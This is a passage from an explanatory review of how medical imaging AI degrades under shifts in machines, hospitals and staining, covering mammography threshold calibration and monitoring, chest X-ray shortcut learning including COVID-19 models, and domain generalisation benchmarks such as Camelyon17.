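An iCAD executive told the team that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and colleagues suspect that the software was trained on too few Philips images. The software was still licensed for all three machines, and at first neither the programme nor its radiologists knew about the difference in scores.

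The low scores are beyond doubt because they come from thousands of images. The figure of 65.7% is much less certain, since it comes from only 35 cancers, including two interval cancers, and has a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 81%. Using a separate threshold for the Philips machine recovered some of the missed cancers but left 8 of the 33 unflagged, and Blum and colleagues still judge the software's performance on this machine to be poor. That may be partly because of where they put the threshold. Specificity was 92.0% on Philips images, higher than on the others, so they could have lowered the threshold further and accepted more false alarms. But they chose and tested the thresholds on the same images, which makes all the results with separate thresholds look somewhat better than they would on new images.

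The people who review the AI's flags will notice a shift like the one in Aberdeen within weeks, because the AI suddenly flags three times as many women. The Swiss shift could go unnoticed for years, because a flagging rate of 5.0% looks like good performance. At least one of the two radiologists had flagged 8.2% of the same Philips mammograms, so the software would have seemed usefully selective. The missed cancers would come to light one at a time, as interval cancers or at a later screen, and some would have been missed even without the shift.

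Having a radiologist also read the images reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Radiologists often read images from several machines in one session, and Blum and colleagues worry that a low score could lead them to dismiss a suspicious finding. Half of the cancers on Philips images scored 28 or less. On the Siemens machine, about a quarter of all women scored 21 or more, so a score of 28 would not much alarm a radiologist used to Siemens images.

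### Calibrating on local images

The obvious remedy, used in Aberdeen, is to set a threshold on local images for each machine and software version. This works only if the calibration images match the ones the AI will read. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) measured the harm from a mismatch. They tested three commercial products on VAI-B, a Swedish platform for evaluating breast-imaging AI. For each product, they set the threshold at which it would find as many cancers as two radiologists had, first on a representative set of images and then on a deliberately unsuitable one.

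The machine's manufacturer mattered most. When the team set thresholds on GE images and applied them to Philips images, cancer detection rose by 11% to 33%, depending on the product, and false positives rose by 63% to 442%. When it applied Philips thresholds to GE images, detection fell by 13% to 33% and false positives fell by 39% to 78%. These three products needed a higher threshold on Philips images than on GE images, whereas the Swiss programme's product needed a lower one. A hospital therefore can't work out the right correction from the manufacturer alone and has to test its own product on its own machines.

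Other mismatches also did harm. Leaving out women with the densest breasts hardly changed the AUC, but thresholds set without them produced 27% to 35% more false positives. Combining healthy women screened in 2008–2012 with cancers from 2015–2019 produced 87% to 130% more false positives, mainly because the machines and their software had changed between the two periods. This last mistake is easy to make because cancers are rare, so a hospital that wants enough of them for calibration will be tempted to collect them over many years.

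Schurz and colleagues also reduced the work by using all 867 cancers from one year of screening and five healthy women for each, about 5,200 examinations, and weighting the healthy women to restore the true proportions. Their estimates were close to those from all of that year's roughly 40,900 examinations. This reduces computing and storage, but the hospital still has to collect the cancer cases. Aberdeen had 450 screen-detected cancers in three years, and a new software version starts with no cancer cases. De Vries and colleagues doubt that many screening centres could gather enough data or have the expertise to adjust thresholds well, and suggest that national datasets could help.

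### GEMINI: Aberdeen again, with live patients

The Aberdeen service later used Mia in live screening, in the GEMINI study of 10,889 women between February and October 2023. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports the results. Both Mia and the software on the X-ray machines had been updated by then. The vendor advised a new calibration before the study began, but there was no time to do this and get the necessary approvals, so the team used thresholds derived from the earlier Aberdeen images.

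These worked reasonably well. At the setting used for live reading, Mia flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the retrospective study. The increase may come from natural variation or the newer machine software. Ordinary double reading found 106 cancers, and the extra review of Mia's flags, described earlier, found 11 more, an increase of 10.4%.

The study's main plan combined this extra review with a simulated change in which Mia replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader that a woman need not be called back. The combined plan would have found the same 11 extra cancers with 0.8% fewer call-backs. Human readings would have fallen by 31% if one person reviewed Mia's extra flags, or by 19% if three did. Follow-up for interval cancers is not yet complete, so nobody knows how many cancers both Mia and the readers missed.

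GEMINI is good evidence that a locally tuned system can help in the place where it once failed badly. It doesn't show that the system would still work after another update, because the team, knowing what had happened before, paused all changes to the X-ray machines for the seven months of the study, which a hospital can't do indefinitely.

### Correcting scores without knowing who has cancer

Waiting for enough cancers on a new machine could take years. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, developed a method that does without them. Several of the researchers worked at Kheiron, the company behind Mia. The method has three steps:

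1. Collect the AI's scores on a reference set from a familiar machine and on recent images from the new one, and work out for each set what share of scores lies below any given value.
2. Match the two sets by rank, so that the score below which 90% of the new machine's images fall corresponds to the score below which 90% of the reference images fall, and so on.
3. Convert every later score from the new machine by this rule and apply the original threshold.

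The conversion replaces a new score s with F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s)), where F_new and F_ref give the shares of new and reference scores at or below a given value. If the new machine changes scores by an increasing function g, as in the simple picture above, the conversion reverses that change.

The team tested the method on a mammography model they had trained themselves, with a Hologic machine as the reference. They measured performance as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. On images from an IMS Giotto machine in Hungary, the correction raised this measure from 0.30 to 0.65. On Siemens and GE images, it hardly changed the measure but restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. About 250 examinations from the new machine were enough, and a busy screening site collects that many within days. The team also simulated a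 software update by sharpening the images. This shifted the balance at once, and the method soon restored it using only the previous two weeks of scores.

One of the method's two assumptions is that cancer is about as common among the new machine's patients as in the reference set. Matching by rank makes the AI flag about the same share of women on both machines, whatever the reason for the difference in scores. If a site starts screening women at higher risk, their scores should go up, and the method would wrongly push them back down. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear, and suggest a delay of a few days so that someone can investigate.

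The conversion also assumes that the AI still ranks the new images well. It keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot improve a poor AUC. Software that adjusts its own output also faces a legal obstacle, because it is a medical device that changes after approval, and the manufacturer has to agree on the adjustment procedure with regulators beforehand.

### Monitoring when cancers are rare

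Somebody first has to notice that a correction is needed. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring of radiology AI as mostly manual and reactive. It relies on sources such as user complaints and occasional audits, and often on confirmed diagnoses. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 of its own imaging algorithms into use. They found few published reports of this kind from elsewhere.

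The difficulty in screening is largely arithmetic. A rate p estimated from n cases has a margin of error of roughly

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

After 1,000 women have been screened, a call-back rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so a jump to 30% is clear. But only about 8 of those women have a cancer that screening will detect, and a sensitivity of 90% estimated from 8 cancers has a margin of about 21 points. The 73 cancers in the London deployment would give a margin of about 7 points. Kelly and colleagues estimate that reaching 5 points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, plus the same number for each subgroup of women a hospital wants to check.

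False alarms therefore show up in days or weeks, and missed cancers in months or years. The Swiss programme needed two years to collect 35 cancers on Philips images. If anyone had compared scores between the machines, they would have noticed the low ones after a few hundred mammograms, without needing any diagnoses. A hospital should watch the whole range of scores on each machine, as well as the overall call-back rate, and treat an unexplained fall as seriously as a rise. It can't work out from a change in scores how many cancers the AI is missing, but it can see which machine to investigate.

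Human readers provide another check, since they can find cancers that the AI misses. A hospital that lets AI work alone loses this check. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could re-read a random sample of the images that the AI has passed as normal. In breast screening, with 8 detectable cancers per 1,000 women and a sensitivity of 90%, about one in every 1,000 unflagged mammograms contains a missed cancer. If sensitivity fell to 66%, about three in 1,000 would. Radiologists would have to re-read many thousands of mammograms to detect this change.

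Hospitals can also track the changes themselves. In the records of one UK medical physics department, Mackenzie and colleagues found between two and six software versions in use at the same time on Hologic machines alone. Manufacturers' notes on what an update changes are not always complete, and sometimes a hospital can't reverse an update that turns out badly, so it makes sense to update one machine first and compare its scores with those from the rest. In Aberdeen the updates happened to be staggered, which helped the team find the cause. Vendors also regularly release new versions of the AI, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* points out, and a new version may need new thresholds even if the X-ray machines have stayed the same.

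### When the ranking fails as well

All these remedies depend on the AI still ranking women well, and sometimes it doesn't. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) reports substantial falls in AUC when mammography models were tested on images from other scanners. Conventional stress tests run beforehand had suggested almost no loss. The paper's own tests, which simulate a change of scanner, predicted the direction of the change in AUC for 96% of combinations of model and scanner but underestimated its size. Such a test can warn a developer that a scanner will cause trouble, but a good result doesn't rule trouble out.

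Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026) report the most extreme failure in *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*. They trained five models on a public collection of digitised American film mammograms. One failed to learn the task, and they tested the other four on images from China, India and the UK. The best model had an AUC of 0.867 on held-out American images, but 0.568 on the Chinese images, 0.547 on the Indian and 0.630 on the British. At a specificity of 95%, its sensitivity fell from 47% to between 11% and 14%.

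No threshold can make such a model accurate, because its scores barely separate cancers from other images. The team tried temperature scaling, a common correction that divides the model's log-odds by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme. This leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it could not raise the AUC, and it improved the probabilities only a little. Two of the models had been pretrained on large collections of mammograms and did somewhat better on some of the foreign images, but their AUCs there were still below 0.7.

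These models differ greatly from the commercial products in Aberdeen, London and Switzerland. They were trained on one small set of scanned film, whereas iCAD trained its product on about 6 million images from more than 100 sites. They also processed single images shrunk to 518 by 518 pixels, while Google's software processes four much larger images together. Falls this large are unusual even in research. Gabbualoy and colleagues cite a review of 89 radiology AI studies in which the median AUC loss on outside data was about 0.03.

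The comparison is therefore a poor guide to what a hospital should expect from a commercial product after a software update. It also cannot show how much of the collapse was due to the machines, because the patients, the share of cancers and the way the labels were made also changed.

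## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital instead of the disease

In the mammography cases, a new machine or software version changed the images, and the AI's scores changed with them. Some chest X-ray models have failed for a different reason. They learned to tell which hospital an image came from, because in their training data this was a good clue to whether the patient was ill.

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They knew of no earlier study that had checked whether neural networks for radiology worked on images from hospitals outside their training data. They trained three versions of the same network, one on images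 from NIH, one on images from Mount Sinai and one on both, and measured each version's AUC on new images.

| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. With thresholds set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases in each test set, its specificity was 71% at the two hospitals and 23% in Indiana.

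The model in the bottom row of the table, trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai, was about as good at each hospital as the model trained only there. Its AUC rose to 0.931 only when the test set mixed images from the two hospitals, which made this internal score misleading. Training on both hospitals did no visible harm in Indiana, where this model did better than the other two.

### How a hospital can predict pneumonia

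Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Suppose a model ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low score. Let a be the share of all pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai (14,515 of 15,868, or 0.915) and b the share of all other images that come from NIH (110,767 of 138,648, or 0.799). A random pneumonia image then outscores a random image without pneumonia with probability ab. If both come from the same hospital they tie, which counts as half, so

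AUC = ab + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = (a + b)/2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues scored each test image only by the pneumonia rate at the hospital it came from, and got an AUC of 0.861 across the two hospitals combined. Within either hospital, the AUC is 0.5 because every image gets the same score.

The same arithmetic accounts for almost all of the 0.931. In 73% of pairs, the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from NIH, so ranking by hospital alone puts them in the right order. Both images are from Mount Sinai in 18% of pairs and from NIH in 7%. Knowing the hospital doesn't help with these pairs, which the model ranks with AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733. Even if it gets the remaining 2% of pairs wrong, the total is 0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 = 0.929.

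Neural networks can easily identify the hospital where a chest X-ray was taken. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to do this was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It partly used the small metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right, which looks different in each hospital, but it could also identify the hospital without the marker. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

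A model trained and used in a single hospital can still learn to recognise where an X-ray was taken instead of the disease. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%).

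### The engineered-prevalence experiment

This shows only that a model could have used the hospital as a shortcut. To test whether the shortcut caused the high internal scores, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the team changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The second column below is calculated from the formula above.

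| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from hospital alone | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal AUC rose whichever hospital had more of the pneumonia cases. If pneumonia were simply easier to see on Mount Sinai's images, moving cases to NIH would have lowered it. When the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the model did about equally well on internal and external test data.

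The experiment is weaker evidence that the shortcut makes a model worse elsewhere. The AUC in Indiana fell in all four unbalanced sets, but the Indiana data included only 39 images with pneumonia. The confidence intervals are nearly 0.2 wide, and those for the highest and lowest results overlap.

It is also unclear how much more pneumonia Mount Sinai really had. A high rate is plausible, because most of its images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. But the software that labelled its images also counted cases in which the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so the difference between the hospitals was partly concept shift.

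### COVID-19 and the worst case

In 2020 many research groups trained models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and many of them took their COVID-19 images from one source and all their other images from another. In the formula above, a and b are then both 1, and a model that recognises the source has a perfect AUC even if it has learned nothing about the disease.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind. It combined 408 COVID-19 images, collected from figures in scientific papers and from websites, with 112,120 NIH images from before the pandemic. They made a second dataset from two collections in the same Spanish region, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, reports that the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 when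 models trained on the first dataset were tested on the second, and from 0.995 to 0.70 when the datasets were swapped. Nine other network designs had a similar gap.

To see which features the models used, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that contributed most to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image, or arrows that someone had drawn on a published figure. The team then swapped markers between images with and without COVID-19. In one example, a marker from a COVID-19 image raised the predicted probability for a healthy patient from about one in a million to about 50%. The opposite swap lowered the probability for a COVID-19 patient only from 99.995% to 98.8%. Both changes were far larger than those from swapping random patches of the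 same size.

Cropping the images to remove most of the markers did not improve results at other hospitals, probably because so many other shortcuts remained. Results did improve when DeGrave trained a model on images with and without COVID-19 from the same hospitals over the same period. This training set had about a twentieth as many images as the second dataset, but the model's external AUC was 0.80 rather than 0.70. The saliency maps still highlighted some shortcuts.

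Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found an even larger drop. They cropped every image to the lungs and trained a model to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia. The COVID-19 images came from a German source and the other pneumonia images from NIH. The AUC was 1.00 on new images from these sources but 0.38 on images from other sources, where the model more often than not rated the other pneumonia images as more likely to show COVID-19 than the actual COVID-19 images. When both kinds of image came from the same Spanish region, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.63.

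*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed papers from the first nine months of 2020 on COVID-19 models for chest X-rays and CT scans. The search found 2,212 papers, of which 61 passed the relevance and quality checks, and the reviewers judged none of the models in those 61 to be of potential clinical use. Of the 61 papers, 47 reported only internal validation. One of the 13 that claimed external validation had tested its model on data used to train it. Several papers used children as the comparison group, which lets a model separate the groups by rib cage size, as Ben Ahmed and colleagues point out. Roberts and colleagues based their verdict on flaws in the studies' methods, so it doesn't show that every model had learned a shortcut.

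### Why training favours shortcuts

On the training distribution, using the hospital improves a model's predictions. The odds of pneumonia were 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH, so by Bayes' rule the same shadow on a lung implies odds about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai as at NIH. A model that minimises its average loss should learn this difference. It goes wrong only when someone uses the model at a hospital where those odds don't apply.

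Shortcuts are also often easier to learn than the disease, because a hospital's marker looks much the same in every image, while pneumonia varies from patient to patient. With the usual loss function for such models, each training example changes the model's score in proportion to p − y, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for disease and 0 for health. Once a marker has brought p close to y in most examples, further training does little to teach the model faint signs in the lungs. Zech and colleagues add that developers often shrink X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, which removes some of the detail radiologists use and can make a model depend more on other clues.

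*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, citing a 2022 paper by D'Amour and colleagues, describes a related problem called underspecification, in which several models can have the same score on test data yet fail in different ways on other data. Suppose a marker m and a lung sign d each separate the training cases perfectly, and a model's score is w × m + (1 − w) × d. Every w from 0 to 1 gives a perfect internal AUC. At a hospital where the marker is unrelated to disease, the model with w = 0 is still perfect, but the model with w = 1 is no better than chance. Developers cannot distinguish these two models with an internal test, and chance details of training, such as the random starting weights, may decide which one they get.

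The COVID-19 results fit this description. When DeGrave repeated the training on the second dataset with new random splits of the data, the standard deviation of the AUC was 0.003 internally and 0.05 externally. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since the internal AUC, at 0.995, has little room to vary.

### How often radiology models get worse elsewhere

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms from studies published between 2015 and early 2021. Of these, 70 (81%) performed worse on external data. The drop was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms, and at least 0.10 for 21. These last two figures are more informative than the first, because chance alone would make about half of all algorithms look slightly worse on a second test. The review found no feature of the studies that predicted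 the size of the drop. Another 2022 review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, could compare internal and external results in 77 studies and found an average fall of 6%, ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% reduction.

These counts describe older models, and newer counts cover few models. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) covered only six, all of which did somewhat worse on outside data. Large losses still occur in experiments with public data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that AUC fell by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 when networks trained on PadChest, a Spanish dataset, were tested on images from two American ones.

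All such reviews leave out models that nobody tested externally, which may be the majority of models. In 2026, *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found external validation in only 40 of 213 studies. Most of the 40 used another public benchmark, sometimes a different year's edition of the one used for training. The reviews also don't show how many of the drops in performance came from shortcuts, since new machines, patients or labelling rules can also lower a score.

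### Finding shortcuts before a hospital uses the model

External validation exposed the problem in both the pneumonia and the COVID-19 models, but it can miss shortcuts that also work at the test hospital. In both of DeGrave's main datasets, men made up a larger share of the patients with COVID-19 than of those without. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex from the X-ray reached AUCs of about 0.95 or higher at hospitals outside their training data. A COVID-19 model could therefore use sex as a shortcut and keep part of its score in the external test. From the size of the drop and the shortcuts that remained, DeGrave and colleagues infer that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of their models' performance. They did not measure the share directly.

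A model's score on external data can also rise for reasons unrelated to the model. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network on NIH images and tested it on images from two hospitals in Hanoi. Its average AUC over ten findings rose from 0.829 on the NIH images to 0.893 on the Hanoi images. This is probably because five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports and made many errors.

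If developers suspect a particular shortcut, they can test the model on cases without it. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained a model to detect collapsed lungs. Its AUC was 0.85 when all the test patients with a collapsed lung had drains and 0.77 when none did. On NIH images the gap was wider, 0.81 against 0.66. Some of the difference may reflect other differences between the groups, since doctors tend to use drains for more serious cases.

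External validation would rarely expose this shortcut, because doctors everywhere use drains. The shortcut would do the most harm in an emergency department, where patients with a collapsed lung don't yet have a drain and most need the diagnosis. But this kind of test finds only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of, and it requires labelled images. Two students had to go through the images by hand to find 300 patients with drains.

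Counterfactual stress tests need less labelling. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, a generative model encodes an X-ray together with recorded facts such as the type of scanner. It then changes the scanner type, keeps the rest of the encoding and generates an image that should show how the same patient would look on the other scanner. The researchers ran pneumonia classifiers on these images and compared the change in performance with the change on real images from the other scanner. The simulation correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall for every classifier, even on a scanner where it rose. Simulated and real changes had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best of the usual tests, which alter properties such as brightness or sharpness. For a change in patients' sex, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 83% of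 cases.

The generative model has to be trained on images from the new scanner, though they don't need diagnoses, so the method can't prepare a hospital for a scanner that nobody has used yet. The method also tests only recorded attributes, so it won't simulate a change of marker if nobody noted which marker each technician used.

Saliency maps don't require anyone to guess the shortcut in advance. DeGrave and colleagues used them successfully, examining many maps and then confirming what they saw by editing the images. Several earlier COVID-19 papers had printed maps for only one to three X-rays and reported no problem. When Ben Ahmed and colleagues used maps to check whether further training had stopped their model from using shortcuts, the results were inconclusive.

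Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether hospitals could use the maps case by case, distrusting a prediction when the map highlights something outside the chest. They examined 303,768 decisions for each of two networks, at NIH, at Stanford and in Hanoi. For each map, they divided the share of the highlighting inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied, and measured how well this ratio separated correct flags from false alarms. For the better network, the AUC was 0.48 at NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The network's own confidence, meaning how far its score was above the threshold, did better at all three, with AUCs between 0.61 and 0.69. Adding the maps to a confidence-based check set up at NIH did not meaningfully improve the check anywhere, and made it worse in Hanoi.

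The reason is partly mathematical. In this type of network, the values of the full map add up to the score, apart from a constant, so the map only shows how the same evidence is distributed across the image. The location of the evidence could still have been informative, but the evidence for false alarms was usually inside the chest too. Chapagai and colleagues summarised the maps in only one way and did not test how radiologists would respond to them.

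In Hanoi, 57% of this network's flags were false alarms. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps reduced it to 50%. Old thresholds caused a bigger problem than any the maps could have revealed. At Stanford the network detected only 0.8% of the patients with fluid in the lungs, compared with 42% at NIH, although it still ranked them well, with an AUC of 0.83. Chapagai and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to use their labelled cases to reset thresholds and confidence scores.

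## Tumour slides from a new hospital: which training methods help

A new threshold cannot fix a model that has learned the wrong features, as some of the chest X-ray models had. A better solution would be to train the model on data from several hospitals, using a method that makes it work at other hospitals too. Researchers often test such methods on microscope slides of tissue, which look different from one laboratory to the next even when the disease is the same.

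A laboratory cuts the tissue into thin slices and stains them, usually with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink. The colours vary with the laboratory's chemicals and timing. The scanner that digitises the slide adds its own differences in colour and sharpness. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) calls models' sensitivity to staining a major barrier to using them.

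### The Camelyon17 benchmark

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with distribution shifts that occur in practice. One of them, Camelyon17-WILDS, has about 456,000 patches from 50 lymph node slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Each patch is about a tenth of a millimetre wide, and the model has to decide whether the patch's centre contains breast cancer that has spread to the node. Three hospitals supply the training data. The fourth supplies data for choosing between models, and the fifth, whose patches looked the most distinctive, supplies data for the final test.

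Half of the patches from each hospital contain tumour. Because prevalence is the same across hospitals, a model can't improve its predictions by recognising the hospital, which was the shortcut in the chest X-ray models. The remaining shift is mostly acquisition shift.

Koh and colleagues trained the same network ten times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Its average accuracy was 93.2% on other patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, where guessing would score 50%. The standard deviation at the fifth hospital was 6.4 percentage points, so two runs with identical data and settings could easily differ by more than ten points. A recent repeat in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gave similar results, with 96.6% at the training hospitals and 78.7% and 67.3% at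 the other two.

The 93.2% somewhat overstates accuracy on new slides, because those patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. Some of the drop could therefore come from new slides rather than a new hospital. To check that the fifth hospital's slides were not simply harder, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so one labelled slide was enough to avoid just over half of the loss.

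### What each training method assumes

R_d is a model's average loss at training hospital d. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) is ordinary training, which minimises the average loss and assumes that future cases come from the same mix of hospitals.

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) minimises the loss at whichever training hospital is currently worst:

minimise over f: max over d of R_d(f)

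The loss on any mixture of the training hospitals is an average of the R_d, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Keeping the largest R_d low therefore protects against a change in the mixture, but it gives no guarantee for a hospital whose slides have colours that none of the training hospitals produced.

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) divides the model into a part that computes features and a linear classifier that turns them into a score. It adds a penalty if different hospitals would need different classifiers for the same features:

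minimise: Σ R_d + λ × Σ (slope of R_d)²

The slope is how fast a hospital's loss changes when every score is multiplied by a number slightly above 1. If the slope is zero at every hospital, none would do better with more or less extreme scores. IRM relies on the assumption that features with a stable relation to the disease across the training hospitals will have the same relation at other hospitals.

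*CORAL*, a form of feature alignment, penalises differences between hospitals in the means and covariances of the features, so that the classifier receives similar input from each. This assumes that the true features have the same distribution at every hospital, which is false under prevalence shift. A perfect tumour feature, equal to 1 for tumour and 0 otherwise, averages 0.5 at a hospital where half the patches contain tumour and 0.05 where one in twenty does. Forcing these averages to match would damage the feature.

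*Stain augmentation* randomly changes the colours of the training images but keeps their labels and the ordinary loss. The developer has to know that colour varies between hospitals, and the random changes have to cover the new hospital's colours without hiding signs of disease.

### A two-hospital example

Suppose a model can use two clues, cell shape and stain darkness. At every hospital, half the patches contain tumour.

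| How often the clue matches the label | Hospital A | Hospital B | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Dark stain | 95% | 85% | 50% |

When the two clues disagree, a model trained with ERM follows the stain, because the stain is right 90% of the time on average. At the new hospital, the model's accuracy falls to 50%. Group DRO also produces a model that follows the stain, since the stain is right 85% of the time even at the worse training hospital. CORAL doesn't penalise using the stain either, because half the patches are dark at both training hospitals, so the stain's mean and variance are the same.

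IRM can stop a model from relying on the stain. A model that relies on it gives a dark patch a 90% probability of tumour, which is too low for hospital A and too high for hospital B. Its score is the log-odds, ln 9 ≈ 2.2, and the slopes are −2.2 × (0.95 − 0.90) = −0.11 at A and +0.11 at B. For cell shape, a probability of 75% is right at both hospitals, so both slopes are zero. With a heavy enough penalty, IRM produces a model that uses cell shape and keeps its 75% accuracy at the new hospital.

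Now suppose the stain matches the label 90% of the time at both A and B. The stain's slopes are then zero too, and its loss is lower, so IRM relies on it just as ERM does. More patches from A and B will not help, but patches from a third hospital where the stain is less reliable would. If a blurry scanner makes cell shape less reliable at B than at A, IRM penalises cell shape, the real sign of disease, and can choose the wrong feature.

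Randomly recolouring the patches solves every version of this example, because the stain then matches the label only half the time in training. But it works only because the developer already knew that the stain was the clue to remove.

### What controlled comparisons found

Koh and colleagues trained the same network ten times with each of the general methods, without colour augmentation. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations.

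| Method | Training hospitals | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% (6.4) |
| Group DRO | 93.7% | 85.5% | 68.4% (7.3) |
| IRM | 91.6% | 86.2% | 64.2% (8.1) |
| CORAL | 95.4% | 86.2% | 59.5% (7.7) |

None of the methods beat ordinary training (ERM) at the fifth hospital. With ten runs each, the gap between ERM and group DRO could be chance, but CORAL's 11-point deficit is too large for that. The benchmark's design probably explains part of this, because a penalty calculated on three hospitals can't control how a model treats colours that are missing from all three.

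Group DRO did help on another WILDS dataset, where the task was to recognise toxic online comments. It raised accuracy for the worst-served demographic group from 56.0% to 70.0%. Every group in the test was also in the training data, as the method assumes.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports a broader comparison, called DomainBed, which tested ERM and eight alternatives on seven image collections, mostly photographs and drawings of everyday objects. It involved training 45,900 networks. No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point. When models were chosen using data from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% and the best alternative, CORAL, averaged 67.2%.

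Their ERM also beat the best published results on four standard collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this came from a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, and they point out that other methods might gain from the same changes. Their result shows that many earlier papers had compared a new method with a weak version of ordinary training, but it doesn't show that the other methods are useless.

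### Choosing a model without the target hospital

Each method has settings, such as the learning rate or the weight of the penalty, and a developer ordinarily keeps those that do best on held-out data. Here the relevant data would come from the new hospital, for which the developer has no labels.

In the Camelyon17 results, accuracy at the fourth hospital was a misleading substitute for accuracy at the fifth. IRM and CORAL had the highest accuracy at the fourth hospital and the lowest at the fifth. Even among runs of ordinary training with the same settings, accuracy varied far more at the fifth hospital than at the fourth. Koh and colleagues conclude that some models work at both hospitals, but that they can't be reliably identified using only the training and validation data.

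Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing a model. A developer can use held-out data from the training domains, which assumes that the new domain is similar to them. The developer can also leave out each training domain in turn and average the results, which assumes that the new domain comes from the same family of domains. The third way, using labelled data from the target domain, works best, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not count it as a valid test.

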